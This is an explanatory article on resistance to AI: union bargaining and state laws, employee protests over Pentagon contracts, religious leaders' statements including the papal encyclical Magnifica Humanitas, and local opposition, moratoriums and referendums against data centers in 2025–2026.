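In Britain the actors' union, Equity, has tried to close the gap that SAG-AFTRA left. In December 2025 it asked members whether they would refuse digital scanning on set to secure better AI terms. Three-quarters of members balloted took part, and 99% of those who voted said yes. The ballot tested opinion and did not authorize a strike, but producers could not easily replace nearly everyone if members refused together, as they could a single extra.

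German law gives workers a say over some workplace AI without a strike. Where staff have elected a works council, an employee body separate from the union, the employer needs the council's agreement to introduce technology that can monitor staff. If they can't agree, a conciliation board decides. Since 2021, a council assessing AI has also been able to call in an expert at the employer's expense. But in January 2024, a Hamburg labor court held that a council could not block a company from letting staff use ChatGPT through their own accounts, because the employer could not see what they did there.

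In South Korea, Hyundai's union announced in January 2026 that no humanoid robot would enter a factory without its agreement. Hyundai plans to use the robots first at a non-union plant in the US state of Georgia.

### The AFL-CIO's position, and the state laws

The AFL-CIO, the largest American labor federation, represents 63 unions and nearly 15 million workers. It wants to shape AI rather than ban it. In October 2025 it published a set of principles, the Workers First Initiative on AI, rejecting the idea that the country must choose between competitiveness and workers' rights, and tied the initiative to a task force working on state laws. Its tone has sharpened since. In April 2026 its president, Liz Shuler, said AI would be a key issue for labor in the midterm elections (Ryan, *Labor To Make AI A Key Issue In Midterms, AFL-CIO Head Says*, 2026). In May she called AI "the single biggest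 threat to working people of our lifetime" if the country fails to harness it (People's World, *AFL-CIO praises Pope Leo’s denunciation of AI’s danger*, 2026).

Some unions have moved toward the concerns of the pause groups. Randi Weingarten, president of the American Federation of Teachers, said that warnings of AI agents extinguishing humanity were "no longer the stuff of science fiction," according to VitalLaw's *AFT president says 'AI safety must be the priority'*. In 2025, her union had agreed to run a $23 million AI training academy for teachers with money from Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. In 2026, the AFL-CIO's technology institute and its allies wrote to Congress about protecting workers, and the Future of Life Institute later added its name, according to the Economic Policy Institute's *More than 40 organizations call on Congress to center workers* (2026).

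Other unions gain from the boom because data centers need electricians, pipefitters and ironworkers. *Labor unions nationwide are navigating the explosive growth of AI* (Hsu and Martin, 2026) found the building trades already benefiting. *Why Isn’t American Labor Leading the Fight Against AI?* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026) argues that many unions see reasons to back the industry. A federation is unlikely to call for a halt when its members include both the electricians who wire data centers and the call-center workers whom AI may replace.

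Unions' gains in state law have been narrow, and the laws protect the public from deception at least as much as they protect jobs. In 2025 Oregon barred AI systems from using the title "nurse," with the backing of the state's nurses' union. California barred AI products from implying that their advice comes from a licensed clinician, under a bill that a health care workers' union co-sponsored. In December, New York adopted a rule that SAG-AFTRA had sought, requiring advertisers to disclose synthetic performers. It took effect in June 2026.

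Bills that would have limited employers directly did worse. In October 2025 Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed the No Robo Bosses Act, which would have required human review before an employer fired or disciplined someone on the basis of software, calling it too broad. He had already vetoed two bills backed by the Teamsters union, in 2023 and 2024, that would have required a trained person aboard heavy self-driving trucks. In 2026 the California labor federation put forward what the AFL-CIO called its most ambitious AI agenda yet.

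### When the people who build AI protest

Workers at AI companies rarely have a union contract, but their employers need their skills. In 2017 Google began analyzing drone footage for the Pentagon under Project Maven. When the work became widely known inside the company in early 2018, more than 3,000 employees signed a letter telling the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, that Google should not be in the business of war. About a dozen resigned. In June, Google said it would not renew the contract, and a week later it published principles that ruled out AI for weapons and for surveillance that violates international norms. That October it withdrew from the bidding for a $10 billion Pentagon cloud contract, partly because the work might conflict with the new principles.

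*Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner et al., 2026) cites Maven as a case in which employee protest halted a company's contracts. It also finds, across 43 disputes over AI, that success is often partial or reversible, as it was with Maven. The Pentagon carried on with other contractors, including Palantir, and Google deleted its weapons pledge in February 2025. Two senior Google executives argued that democracies should lead in AI, and that companies and governments with shared values should work together to support national security. The pledge the protesters had won was a company policy that no outsider could enforce and that Google could withdraw without anyone's permission.

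Google had also become less tolerant of protest. In April 2024 it fired about 50 people after sit-ins over Project Nimbus, a cloud contract with the Israeli government. American labor law clearly protects workers who act together over pay and conditions, but it is much less clear whether it protects those who protest how customers use their employer's products.

The dispute returned in February 2026, when the Pentagon pressed AI companies to permit any lawful use of their models. Anthropic refused to drop its bans on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees signed an open letter, "We Will Not Be Divided," asking their leaders to refuse the same uses. Almost immediately, OpenAI announced a Pentagon agreement that it said included equivalent limits, but its head of robotics, Caitlin Kalinowski, resigned over it. In April, hundreds of Google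 employees asked Pichai to refuse classified military work, and within days news outlets reported a classified agreement between Google and the Pentagon.

The 2026 letters drew wide attention but did not stop either deal. In 2018 Google gave up a contract reportedly worth $9 million at the start, but by 2026 a company that refused the Pentagon could lose its business across the federal government. Some employees have sought more leverage by unionizing. In 2025 about 300 staff at Google DeepMind in London were reportedly seeking to join the Communication Workers Union, partly over military sales.

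### How many workers do these wins reach?

Most American workers have no contract in which to put an AI clause. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Union Members* (2026) gives the figures for 2025:

| Group | Share who are union members |
|---|---|
| All wage and salary workers | 10.0% |
| Public sector | 32.9% |
| Private sector | 5.9% |
| Transportation and warehousing | 13.6% |
| Professional and technical services | 1.3% |
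| Insurance | 1.2% |
| Finance | 0.8% |

Union membership is lowest in some of the office industries where chatbots can do a large part of the work. Few insurance clerks, for example, have a union that could call a strike like the ones dockworkers can use to close ports along a whole coast.

A clause also binds only the employers that sign it. The writers' contract lists more than 200 companies, including subsidiaries of Disney, Warner Bros. and Amazon. It doesn't bind OpenAI, an advertising agency in another country or a teenager making films with a video generator. If those producers take audiences from the studios, union members could keep every protection in the contract and still lose work. Freelance illustrators can't easily bargain as the writers did, because American antitrust law generally treats independent contractors who agree on prices as a cartel.

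Unions reply that their numbers are growing. In 2025 they represented 16.5 million workers, the most in 16 years, according to the Economic Policy Institute's *Union membership rose in 2025*. The workforce also grew, so the share of workers they represent barely rose, from 11.1% to 11.2%. AI may bring in new members. About 2,100 technology workers at the University of California filed for union recognition in 2026, partly because of a threat to their jobs, People's World reported.

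They also argue that contracts set examples. Robert Bruno, a labor scholar at the University of Illinois, told Bloomberg Government's *Trump’s AI Plan Leaves Labor Groups Wanting More Tech Guardrails* that workplace bargaining has historically come before state and federal policy. Non-union employers have sometimes matched union wages to keep unions out. They could do the same with AI terms, but there is little evidence so far that they have.

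Unions and their allies also want to change the rules of bargaining. The Economic Policy Institute's *Strengthening collective bargaining to protect workers from AI* calls for stronger rights in federal law. The Roosevelt Institute's *Building Worker Power in an AI Economy* favors industry-wide bargaining, as in several European countries, and public boards that set standards for every employer in a trade. California already has such a board for fast food, and the law that created it raised the minimum wage at large chains to $20 an hour in 2024, although almost none of the workers belonged to a union. A similar board for call centers or warehouses could set rules on notice and human review.

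## What do religious critics object to, and what do they ask for?

When the AFL-CIO warned about AI in May 2026, it also praised Pope Leo XIV, who had just published *Magnifica Humanitas* ("Magnificent Humanity"), an encyclical on protecting the human person in the age of AI. An encyclical is a long letter in which a pope sets out Catholic teaching. Leo signed it on the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum* ("Of New Things"), Pope Leo XIII's response to the misery of factory workers, and chose his name partly because of that letter.

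In *Rerum Novarum*, Leo XIII taught that employers owed workers a living wage, that the state should protect the poor, and that workers had a right to form associations. He did not oppose factories, and he defended private property and rejected socialism. His teachings on labor took years to become law, and did so only where someone turned them into a bill. In the United States, the priest John A. Ryan used them to argue for a living wage in 1906, then helped write Minnesota's minimum wage law of 1913.

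### The argument of *Magnifica Humanitas*

Leo XIV holds that technology is neither neutral nor inherently evil. Denying that it is neutral challenges the common defense that a tool is only as good or bad as its user. For example, a hiring program trained on a company's biased records may turn good candidates away even if the manager who runs it means well. In *Presentation of the Encyclical Letter "Magnifica Humanitas"*, delivered at the Vatican on May 25, Leo XIV (2026) said he had heard of algorithms that keep people from healthcare, jobs and security because of data "tainted by prejudice and injustice." But he doesn't condemn AI outright. He spoke warmly of engineers trying to relieve suffering and told his audience not to fear the technology.

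Leo also argues that human dignity does not depend on ability, and that nobody can be reduced to "productivity, to cognitive performance, or to mere data." Companies often describe progress in AI by ranking machines and people on the same tests. If a person's worth came from scoring well on tests, a machine that outscored everyone would be worth more than anyone, and a newborn or someone with dementia would already count for little. Catholics base this view of dignity on the belief that God made each person, but people who believe in human rights for other reasons can accept the conclusion. The principle alone is not enough to determine when it is wrong for an employer to replace a clerk with a chatbot.

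Leo describes the choice ahead as one between Babel and Jerusalem. In the Book of Genesis, the people of Babel build a tower to reach heaven and make a name for themselves, and God scatters them. In the Book of Nehemiah, a discouraged people rebuild the ruined walls of Jerusalem, with many households repairing the stretch nearest their own homes. Both are building projects, so the comparison is about who takes part and whom the work serves. Leo wants the people who design AI to decide its future together with the people it affects, and rich countries to decide together with poor ones. But any AI company could borrow the image and say that it is building Jerusalem.

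His most quoted demand is that AI be "disarmed," a word he said he chose to attract attention. He meant freeing AI from uses that make it a means of domination, exclusion and death, and putting it, like nuclear energy, at the service of everyone. He compared this to the Church's long campaign for nuclear disarmament, though he was not calling for AI to be dismantled like a warhead. Part of the demand is literal, since he objects to weapons so autonomous that people can hardly control them. The rest is closer to a standard for judging policies than to a policy. Leo said the Church has no technical answers and doesn't want to displace experts.

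That vagueness makes the document easy to endorse. McLellan (2026) reports in *Bill Gates and Silicon Valley congressman latest to endorse pope's AI encyclical* that it was still gaining support among technology leaders and policymakers three months after its release. Gates's approval shows how far the message spread, but people in the industry can praise a call for AI to serve the common good without changing what they do. Some readers worry instead that such a message could have too much influence. In *RTMH*, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz thinks that some pressure toward peace, mercy and care for the poor is good as part of a balance, and that Europe shows the danger of having no balance.

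Others question whether the Church should give advice on governance at all, given its own record, most obviously its handling of sexual abuse by priests. Hurley (2026), in *The Catholic Church has had its own governance failures*, finds the question fair but argues that a close reading of the encyclical shows Leo understands those failures, which helps answer the charge of hypocrisy. Critics could add that the Church's record supports one of Leo's main points, his call for "public control" of AI, because bishops who answered to nobody outside the Church protected it at the expense of children.

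### What American religious leaders have asked for

A year before the encyclical, two evangelical ministers with ties to Donald Trump wrote to him about AI. Samuel Rodriguez had spoken at Trump's first inauguration, and Johnnie Moore had sat on an evangelical board that advised his first campaign. In the letter, which appears in the Future of Life Institute's *Christianity in the Age of AI* (2025), they tell Trump that he leads the world "by Divine Providence," that America must win the AI race, and that they don't want the AI revolution to slow down. They support rapidly developing tools for medicine and other everyday needs, but oppose building "autonomous smarter-than-human machines that nobody knows how to control." They also suggest an advisory council that would include religious people and ethicists.

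The letter is less deferential to the president than it sounds. Perrigo points out in *With Letter to Trump, Evangelical Leaders Join the AI Debate* that the president had embraced a race with China to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do any task better than a human expert. Moore and Rodriguez want America to win the race without building, at least for now, the kind of AI that many of the competitors want. Their position is consistent if AI that stays a tool can deliver most of the benefits. It is harder to hold if the system that finds cures fastest is also the most autonomous one, because improving medicine would then mean getting closer to the machines they fear.

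Other religious leaders wrote to Congress to oppose preemption of state AI rules. In 2025 the National Association of Evangelicals joined a letter against a ban on state AI laws that Republicans had put into a budget bill and linked to broadband funding. The Senate removed that ban by 99 votes to 1. Supporters of preemption then tried to attach a similar measure to the annual defense bill, and on November 24 a wider group wrote to the leaders of both parties in both chambers. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025), a group that lobbies for AI rules, published the letter. The signers ask Congress "neither to halt progress nor unleash chaos." They include the head of the National Association of Evangelicals, 19 rabbis, two leaders of Mormon Women for Ethical Government, the Buddhism & AI Initiative, and the founder of Liberty Counsel, a conservative Christian legal group.

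In April 2026, after the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over autonomous weapons and surveillance, 20 religious leaders wrote to the senior members of the congressional committees that oversee the military. They wrote that the decision to take a life "must never be delegated to a machine" (Axios, 2026). They also objected that the Pentagon's rule requiring "appropriate levels of human judgment" is badly defined, and that the Secretary of Defense can change it at any time without Congress. Google was similarly free to drop its promise not to build AI for weapons, and it did. The leaders sent the letter as Congress prepared to debate the next defense bill, which could have put limits into law.

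These letters turn some of Leo's broad principles into requests that an official can grant or refuse.

| Subject | Leo XIV, presenting the encyclical | American religious leaders, writing to Congress |
|---|---|---|
| Work | Nobody can be reduced to productivity | Protect workers from opaque, exploitative decisions by algorithms |
| Weapons | Decisions about technology must never be separated from conscience and responsibility | Limit AI weapons by law, so that no machine decides to take a life |
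| Children | Parents and teachers are deeply worried about younger generations | Protect children from "predatory digital environments" |
| Concentrated power | Great technical power needs public control | Let states keep making their own AI rules |

The US Catholic bishops have also written to congressional leaders. According to the USCCB's *U.S. Bishops Tell Congressional Leadership that AI Must Serve All of Humanity*, their letter covers family life, labor, healthcare, education, politics, warfare, energy and the environment. This range reflects the breadth of Catholic teaching, but the bishops don't identify which action legislators should take first.

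### From letters to congregations

Most of these statements come from leaders, and few ordinary worshippers have read them. To try to reach congregations, the Alliance for Secure AI, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, convened a group called Faith Leaders for Secure AI and invited members to a first online meeting in June 2026. The Alliance's *Faith Leaders for Secure AI* offers pastors sermon ideas, model policies for church use of AI and an eight-week study course. Its main argument is that pastors speak every week to people lawmakers rarely reach.

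Pastors who join don't have to raise money, endorse a policy or even tell anyone they have joined. This makes it easy to recruit clergy whose congregations disagree about politics, or who feel they know too little about the technology. But a long membership list would be weak evidence of how many members would phone a senator. A union's strike vote is better evidence of commitment, because the people voting yes are risking their pay.

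Money and staff for this work often come from AI safety groups. The Future of Life Institute hosts the evangelical letter, and its representatives shared it with journalists. It also supports a program that trains pastors and imams, which the Institute for Security and Technology runs with the group AI and Faith. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Meet the Religious Voices and Responsible AI Steering Committee* lists members from the Muslim website IslamiCity and a mosque in Washington State. Muslim leaders have also taken public positions. In January 2023 Sheikh Abdallah bin Bayyah, a leading Islamic jurist based in Abu Dhabi, joined Jewish and Catholic leaders in backing the Rome Call for AI Ethics, whose principles include transparency and accountability.

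The evangelical letter suggests that secular funders have limited influence over religious critics, even though their funding may look like a step toward controlling them. The institute wants a pause, but the ministers whose letter it promoted told Trump that they did not want AI to slow down.

### Those who refuse AI

The clearest refusals come from Haredi, or strictly Orthodox, Jews. Shtetl, a news site about Haredi life, reported that in early 2023 the rabbinical court of the Skver Hasidic community in New Square, New York, ruled that AI is "prohibited in all cases, in every way and form," even by phone. The rabbis' main fear was exposure to heresy. That June, 25 prominent Haredi rabbis signed a ban on chatbots, according to the Jewish journal Sapir.

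By 2026 religious critics were objecting to more than heresy. On January 4, the heads of more than a dozen yeshivas (schools for religious study) and four Hasidic dynasties met in Lakewood, New Jersey, and planned a day of fasting over AI. Keene interviewed some of them for *These rabbis are making a case against AI*. One worried that people used to chatbots that tell them what they want to hear will get worse at handling disagreement at home. Others objected to using AI to study the Torah, because they see the effort of study as holy in itself. In their view, a man who has AI write his commentary for the Sabbath meal has done none of the work that gives it religious value.

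These rabbis differ from the other religious critics in what they want and from whom. The Skver court told its own followers not to use a product, and asked nothing of Congress or OpenAI. It has far more authority over its followers than the pope has over most Catholics. Even so, a complete ban is unlikely to last. In 2012 some 40,000 Haredi men filled a New York baseball stadium for a rally against the internet, but their leaders eventually accepted filtered devices. Many Haredi families now earn their living from online business. *The Haredim's New, Liberal Friend* (Spiriton, 2026) found AI spreading in strictly Orthodox communities in Israel despite a call against it from the large Gur Hasidic group.

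Some Christians also come close to refusing AI altogether. In his 2025 book *Against the Machine*, the English writer Paul Kingsnorth, a convert to Orthodox Christianity, treats AI as part of a long spiritual assault on human nature. But Leo, the evangelical ministers, and the signers of the letters to Congress assume that people will keep using AI, and they argue over its limits.

### Did the Vatican lend the industry moral cover?

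Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, was one of the speakers who presented *Magnifica Humanitas* beside the pope. Leo thanked Olah for accepting the Vatican's invitation and said that the Church would "walk together" with him. Earlier that month, Anthropic and OpenAI had met religious groups at a roundtable called the "Faith-AI Covenant." The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Tech is turning increasingly to religion* (2026) reported that advocates of AI regulation were skeptical.

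Their suspicion applies equally to Olah's appearance. Far more people will see a photograph of a pope with an AI executive than will read an encyclical. The photograph suggests that the Church trusts at least this AI company, even though Anthropic builds some of the most capable models in the world and competes to stay ahead. A company could gain that reputation without accepting any rules, then use it to argue that rules are unnecessary.

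Olah's speech is the best answer to the suspicion that Anthropic wants only a blessing from religious communities. Olah (2026) said that every frontier lab, including Anthropic, is subject to commercial and geopolitical pressure, as well as pride and ambition, and that these can conflict with doing the right thing. Olah argued that good intentions don't remove these incentives, so the world needs people outside them who will be "our earnest, thoughtful, critics." According to the Catholic Herald's *Anthropic co-founder points to 3 ethical challenges of AI*, Olah wanted religious communities, governments and others to "push events in a better direction." A company seeking only a blessing would have little reason to tell its audience not to rely on its good intentions.

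Still, candor can improve a company's image too, and admitting to bad incentives doesn't change them. Better evidence would be whether Anthropic supported or fought a Church request that would cost it money or delay a model, such as a call for a binding law. Microsoft and IBM signed an earlier Vatican pledge, the Rome Call, at its launch in 2020, but it was voluntary and carried no penalties.

### What religious groups bring to a coalition

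Religious groups have members who already meet. Gallup found in 2024 that 30% of Americans attended services weekly or almost weekly, about three times the share of workers who belong to a union. A pause group has to find its supporters one at a time, but a congregation already has a building, a mailing list and a leader people know. Its members may not agree with the statements made in their name, however. Christian Daily's *'AI must remain under human control,' say Christian and Jewish leaders* covers a joint statement that invokes more than six billion people of faith, almost none of whom were consulted.

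Religious critics also make moral arguments that don't depend on forecasts. A researcher who warns of extinction has to defend an estimate of how likely it is, and an economist who warns of job losses has to say how many. Someone who believes a machine must never decide to kill a person can hold that view even if the machine makes fewer mistakes than a soldier would. This makes the position hard to refute with better technology, but also makes compromise harder. A general who thinks autonomous weapons would save civilians will want to know why the principle matters more than those lives.

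In the United States, religious critics' standing in both parties may matter most. Republicans were less likely than Democrats to say in an AP-NORC poll that AI is developing too fast, and an evangelical minister who prayed at Trump's inauguration can reach them in a way that a union president can't. Kim, who heads the National Association of Evangelicals, made the religious case to The Wall Street Journal's business readers in *A Christian Vision for the Future of AI* (2026). In October 2025, Kim had signed a statement on AI ethics at the Vatican with a multifaith group.

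Religious leaders can lose credibility with some of their members when they speak on a politically divisive issue, as Pope Francis did in his 2015 encyclical on the environment, *Laudato si'*. Nan Li, Joseph Hilgard and colleagues surveyed Americans before and after its release for *Cross-pressuring Conservative Catholics?* (2016). Some conservative Catholics who had heard of the encyclical came to see the pope as less credible on climate change, instead of becoming more worried about it. Climate change had divided the parties for years by 2015, and AI has not yet divided them as much. If it does, members may listen to their party before their religious leaders.

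## Why did data centers become the main target, and have protests slowed building?

People who object to a data center often need only four votes on a seven-member county board, whereas religious leaders who want limits on AI weapons need an act of Congress.

American companies can train an AI model without a permit wherever they have the computers, but a data center's developer depends on the officials and utilities where it is built. If the site is farmland, the county or city usually has to rezone it after a public hearing. A utility has to supply as much electricity as a small city uses, at rates that state regulators oversee. The project may also need a water connection, an air-quality permit for its backup diesel generators, and a tax break. Because the developer needs nearly all of these, opponents may be able to stop a project by blocking only one.

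Federal efforts to override state AI laws have mostly left this local power alone. In December 2025 President Trump ordered officials to challenge state AI laws and draft a national law to replace them, but told the officials not to propose overriding state laws on data center infrastructure, apart from general permitting reforms.

People also don't need special knowledge to speak at a public hearing. A neighbor can object to a data center by playing the board a recording of cooling fans, whereas a novelist who sues over training data needs a lawyer and probably an expert witness.

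### Which complaints does the evidence support?

In April 2026 Gallup asked people who opposed a local data center for their reasons (*Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*). Half mentioned the centers' use of resources, including 18% who named water and 18% who named energy. About one in five mentioned local quality of life, and a similar share mentioned costs, such as higher utility bills. Sixteen percent mentioned pollution, including noise.

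Good evidence supports the worry about electricity bills, though the effect varies by place. AI computing worldwide draws tens of gigawatts, comparable to New York State, according to *AI data centers* by Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI's growth. A single chatbot query uses less energy than a microwave does in ten seconds, so the strain comes from concentrating so much computing on a few local grids. PJM runs the grid for 13 states between New Jersey and Illinois. Its independent market monitor calculated that data centers added $9.3 billion to the cost of securing enough power plants for the year that began in June 2025, and customers across the region share that cost.

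New demand can also lower prices. A 2025 Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory study found that states where electricity use had grown tended to see lower average prices, because utilities spread the fixed cost of their wires over more sales. A big new customer lowers prices while the grid has spare capacity but raises them once the utility has to build more. In Virginia, which has more data centers than any other state, the legislature's auditors concluded in 2024 that data centers were paying their share at the time, but that serving their growth could add $14 to $37 a month to a typical household's bill by 2040.

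Data centers use a small share of the country's water, but complaints about their water use are sometimes justified locally. The Berkeley laboratory estimates that US data centers directly consumed about 48 million gallons a day in 2023. The country draws about 320 billion gallons a day from rivers, lakes and wells. Virginia's auditors found that most centers there used no more water than a large office building. But a big center that cools itself by evaporation can use millions of gallons on a hot day, which is a serious concern for a small town in a dry area. Developers can avoid this by recirculating water or cooling with air, though these methods usually use more electricity.

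Noise affects fewer people, but it is hard to dispute. Cooling fans run day and night, and about a third of Virginia's data centers were close to housing when the auditors studied them. Noise rules written for loud parties may not cover a constant low hum. In Memphis, the main complaint is air quality. Residents of Boxtown, a mostly Black neighborhood, fought the gas turbines that power Colossus 1, the data center that Elon Musk's AI company opened nearby in 2024. The county approved 15 turbines in 2025 over their objections.

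Secrecy is the complaint developers could most easily fix. Eric Bonds, a sociologist at the University of Mary Washington, found that 25 of 31 Virginia localities with data centers or proposals for them had signed nondisclosure agreements. Developers say they need confidentiality to keep land prices down and hide their plans from competitors. Because of these agreements, residents may not learn until late in the process which company will use the building or how much power and water it expects to need.

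Critics are also right that data centers provide few permanent jobs. A developer planned a $550 million data center at a former paper mill in Jay, Maine, with more than 800 construction jobs and at least 100 permanent ones, according to *Governor Mills Announces Decision on LD 307*, from the Office of Governor Janet Mills. That is up to $5.5 million of investment per permanent job. The town still wanted the project. The mill had supplied about 22% of Jay's tax base before it closed in 2023, and a data center pays property tax however few people work there. Among Americans who told Gallup they favor a local data center, 55% mentioned jobs and only 13% mentioned tax revenue, although tax revenue is usually the more dependable benefit.

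### How fast did opposition grow?

Most published figures on the opposition come from Data Center Watch, a project of the AI security firm 10a Labs. It counts local groups that organize against data centers, and the projects that developers cancel or postpone while facing opposition.

| Period | Opposition groups | Projects blocked or delayed |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 to early 2025 | At least 142, in 24 states | $64 billion |
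| Second quarter of 2025 | | $98 billion |
| End of 2025 | 396 | |
| First quarter of 2026 | 833, in 49 states | About $130 billion, at least 75 projects |
| Second quarter of 2026 | | $68 billion, 45 projects |

The early figures come from Data Center Watch's *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed* and *Q2 2025 Update*. Fortune (2026) reported the rise from 396 groups to 833. Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026) gives the totals for that quarter, and TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026) gives the totals for the following quarter.

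These numbers show the direction of change better than its size. Data Center Watch's free summaries don't explain how it decides that opposition, rather than a power shortage or a lost tenant, held up a project, and it sells the project-level data separately. Its customers want to know about political risk, which gives it some incentive to find a lot of it. The count of groups doesn't measure how many people belong to them, and part of the jump in early 2026 may reflect more thorough searching. *Local opposition blocked $68 billion worth of data center projects* (Uko, 2026), a press report, also shortened "blocked or delayed" to "blocked" in its headline.

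The drop in the second quarter of 2026 doesn't necessarily mean opposition faded. Data Center Watch (2026) noted in *Briefing 09/24/2026* that state and local governments increasingly restrict data centers before anyone proposes one. Projects that are never proposed can't be counted as blocked.

In Gallup's March 2026 survey, 71% of Americans opposed building an AI data center in their area, and 48% were strongly opposed. Only 53% opposed a nuclear power plant, and opposition to nuclear plants has never exceeded 63% since Gallup began asking in 2001. In a survey of 3,200 adults, the University of Virginia's *Data Center Opinion Project* found that 65% opposed a local data center.

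Most of these people can't live near a large data center. The big ones cluster in places such as Northern Virginia, Dallas and Phoenix, while Gallup found no meaningful difference in opposition between cities, suburbs and the countryside. Many respondents were reacting to a hypothetical data center, so their answers are a poor guide to how a particular town would behave, as Jay shows, though a county board still has to take them seriously.

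Opposition also grew. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026) reports that 49% of adults opposed a local data center in a survey that ended in March and 61% in one that ended on July 19. Support fell from 21% to 14%. Annenberg finds less opposition than Gallup partly because it offers a neutral answer, which a quarter of people chose in July. Annenberg had finished nearly all of its July interviews before protesters rallied against data centers in 42 states on July 18, so the rallies didn't cause the rise. The growing opposition probably contributed to the rallies.

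Brookings called data centers a proxy for wider worry about AI, but the Annenberg survey gives some reason to doubt this. Opposition to local data centers rose 12 points in four months, while people's expectations of AI barely changed. Heavy users of AI are more hopeful about it than nonusers, yet 60% of them opposed a local data center, nearly as many as the 64% of nonusers. In Gallup's survey, most of the reasons people gave for opposing data centers concerned the building and its surroundings. A weaker form of Brookings' argument could still hold. People who already distrusted AI may have realized in 2026 that they could do something about a data center, and they may cite water and traffic because a zoning board can act on those objections.

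### Moratoriums in Maine, New York and Texas

Legislators in 14 states, from both parties, proposed statewide moratoriums in early 2026, according to Data Center Watch. Maine's legislature was the first to pass one. Its bill, LD 307, would have barred data centers larger than 20 megawatts until November 2027 (Budion, 2026, *Despite initial support, Legislature fails to override Mills’ veto*).

Governor Janet Mills, a Democrat, vetoed the bill on April 24 because it did not exempt a project in Jay that had strong local support. She told legislators that a moratorium was otherwise appropriate, given what large data centers had done to the environment and electricity rates in other states. She also promised a council to study data centers and signed a separate law that excludes them from the state's business tax incentives. Five days after the veto, the House voted 72 to 65 to override it, about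 20 votes short of the required two-thirds, and the Senate voted 20 to 11 to sustain it (Kail, *Maine Legislature fails to reverse Janet Mills' veto of data center ban*).

New York put the first statewide moratorium into effect on July 14, when Governor Kathy Hochul signed an executive order pausing discretionary state environmental permits for data centers that can use 50 megawatts or more. The pause lasts until the state completes an environmental study, according to Foley (2026), a law firm. Hochul expects the study to take about a year, but the order sets no deadline. It exempts centers that mainly serve purposes such as manufacturing, medical care and education. Requests to connect data centers to the state's grid totaled nearly 12 gigawatts as of May, according to Linklaters (2026), while New York's peak demand from all users is a little over 30 gigawatts.

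The state legislature passed a stricter bill. According to Best Law Firms' *New York State Legislature Passes First-in-the-Nation Data Center Moratorium*, it bars the environmental agency from issuing any approval for data centers of 20 megawatts or more for a year after the governor signs it. Centers already under construction could continue. *New York Lawmakers Say the State's Data Center Moratorium Doesn't Go Far Enough* (Dalban, 2026) reported that supporters rallied on December 2 for Hochul to sign the bill.

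Texas is the more surprising case, because its Republican leaders had courted the industry. On August 3, Governor Greg Abbott halted new data center connections to the state's main grid until regulators audited up to 300 projects waiting to connect (Cobler, 2026, *Texas data center projects must stop until state audits them*). The research firm BloombergNEF estimated that the audit could delay 49.8 gigawatts of demand and cost developers up to $15 billion (Patel, 2026, *Texas Audit Could Delay 49.8 GW of Data Center Load*). In September, Abbott extended the pause to environmental permits. *Texas pauses environmental permit approval for data centers* (Cobler, 2026) described this as the latest in a series of escalating steps before the November election.

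State regulators were reviewing the permits again by November 18, two weeks after the vote, according to *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause* (Rains, 2026). The pause had lasted less than two months. The audit also had a practical purpose, and the grid operator had planned to examine some of the projects before Abbott stepped in. DCD's *Abbott halts new Texas data center permits pending ERCOT audit* gave December as the operator's target for finishing the audit. Still, a politician can win credit with voters for announcing a pause and lose little when it quietly ends.

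Some of the local pauses may matter as much as the state ones. DCD, a trade publication, reported in September that the board of Loudoun County, Virginia, had voted to pause new data center applications. Loudoun has the world's densest cluster of data centers, so its residents know from experience what living near them is like, and the county collects hundreds of millions of dollars a year in taxes from them.

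According to Uko, President Trump said that communities opposing data centers "want to end up being backwards and poor."

### What voters decided

Port Washington, a small city north of Milwaukee, held the first referendum of this kind on April 7, 2026. Vantage Data Centers was planning a huge campus there, and the city had agreed to support it through a tax incremental district. In such a district, a city pays for roads and pipes up front and recovers the money from the extra property tax the development brings in. Voters passed the measure by 2,710 to 1,371, and it requires their approval before the city creates a district with a value or project costs above $10 million, according to Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026* (2026).

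The vote didn't stop the campus, because the rule applies only to future districts, according to Wen's (2026) fact check, *Did Port Washington voters stop a $458 million data center project?* Business groups had sued to keep the measure off the ballot, arguing that it conflicted with state law. A judge refused to block it but said they could return to court if it passed, WUWM reported. The vote mainly served as an example, and Katzenberger (2026), in *Wisconsin city passes nation’s first anti-data-center referendum*, wrote that the measure's backers saw it as a possible blueprint for opponents elsewhere.

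Opponents elsewhere did use the ballot. On November 3, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centers and favored limits in 40 of them (Bonatesta, 2026, *Voters favored limiting data center development*).

| Measure | Number | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Full ban on data centers | 5 | Approved |
| Partial ban, for example on large centers only | 12 | Approved |
| Six-month moratorium | 3 | Approved |
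| New zoning rules | 2 | Approved |
| Voter approval for big developments | 2 | Approved |
| Financial guarantees from developers | 1 | Approved |
| Non-binding statement against data centers | 2 | Approved |
| Non-binding statement in favor | 7 | Defeated |
| Rezoning or other permission to build | 6 | Defeated |
| Review requirement in Harwood, North Dakota | 1 | Defeated |

Harwood was the only place where voters rejected a limit. Voters had also approved limits in all six local votes earlier in the year. Two more votes in Clarksville, Arkansas, and one in Mandan, North Dakota, were due in December.

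Opponents won 46 of 47 votes, which is remarkable in American politics, but the places that voted were not typical. Twenty-one of the 41 measures were in Ohio, and many went on the ballot because residents were already angry enough to collect signatures. Nine of the 41 had no legal force. The bans mostly cover small towns and townships, which leaves developers plenty of other land. The November results do show that opponents can win votes as well as fill hearing rooms, and that the issue reaches across party lines. They also followed years of work by people who got little attention before 2026. Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, stressed the role of Black environmental organizers, who had long fought over pollution and utility costs.

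### How much has AI development slowed?

Projects described as "blocked or delayed" may have been canceled, postponed, or moved to another site, where some still open on time. Only cancellation permanently removes computing capacity, and even then the company may make up for it by enlarging another site.

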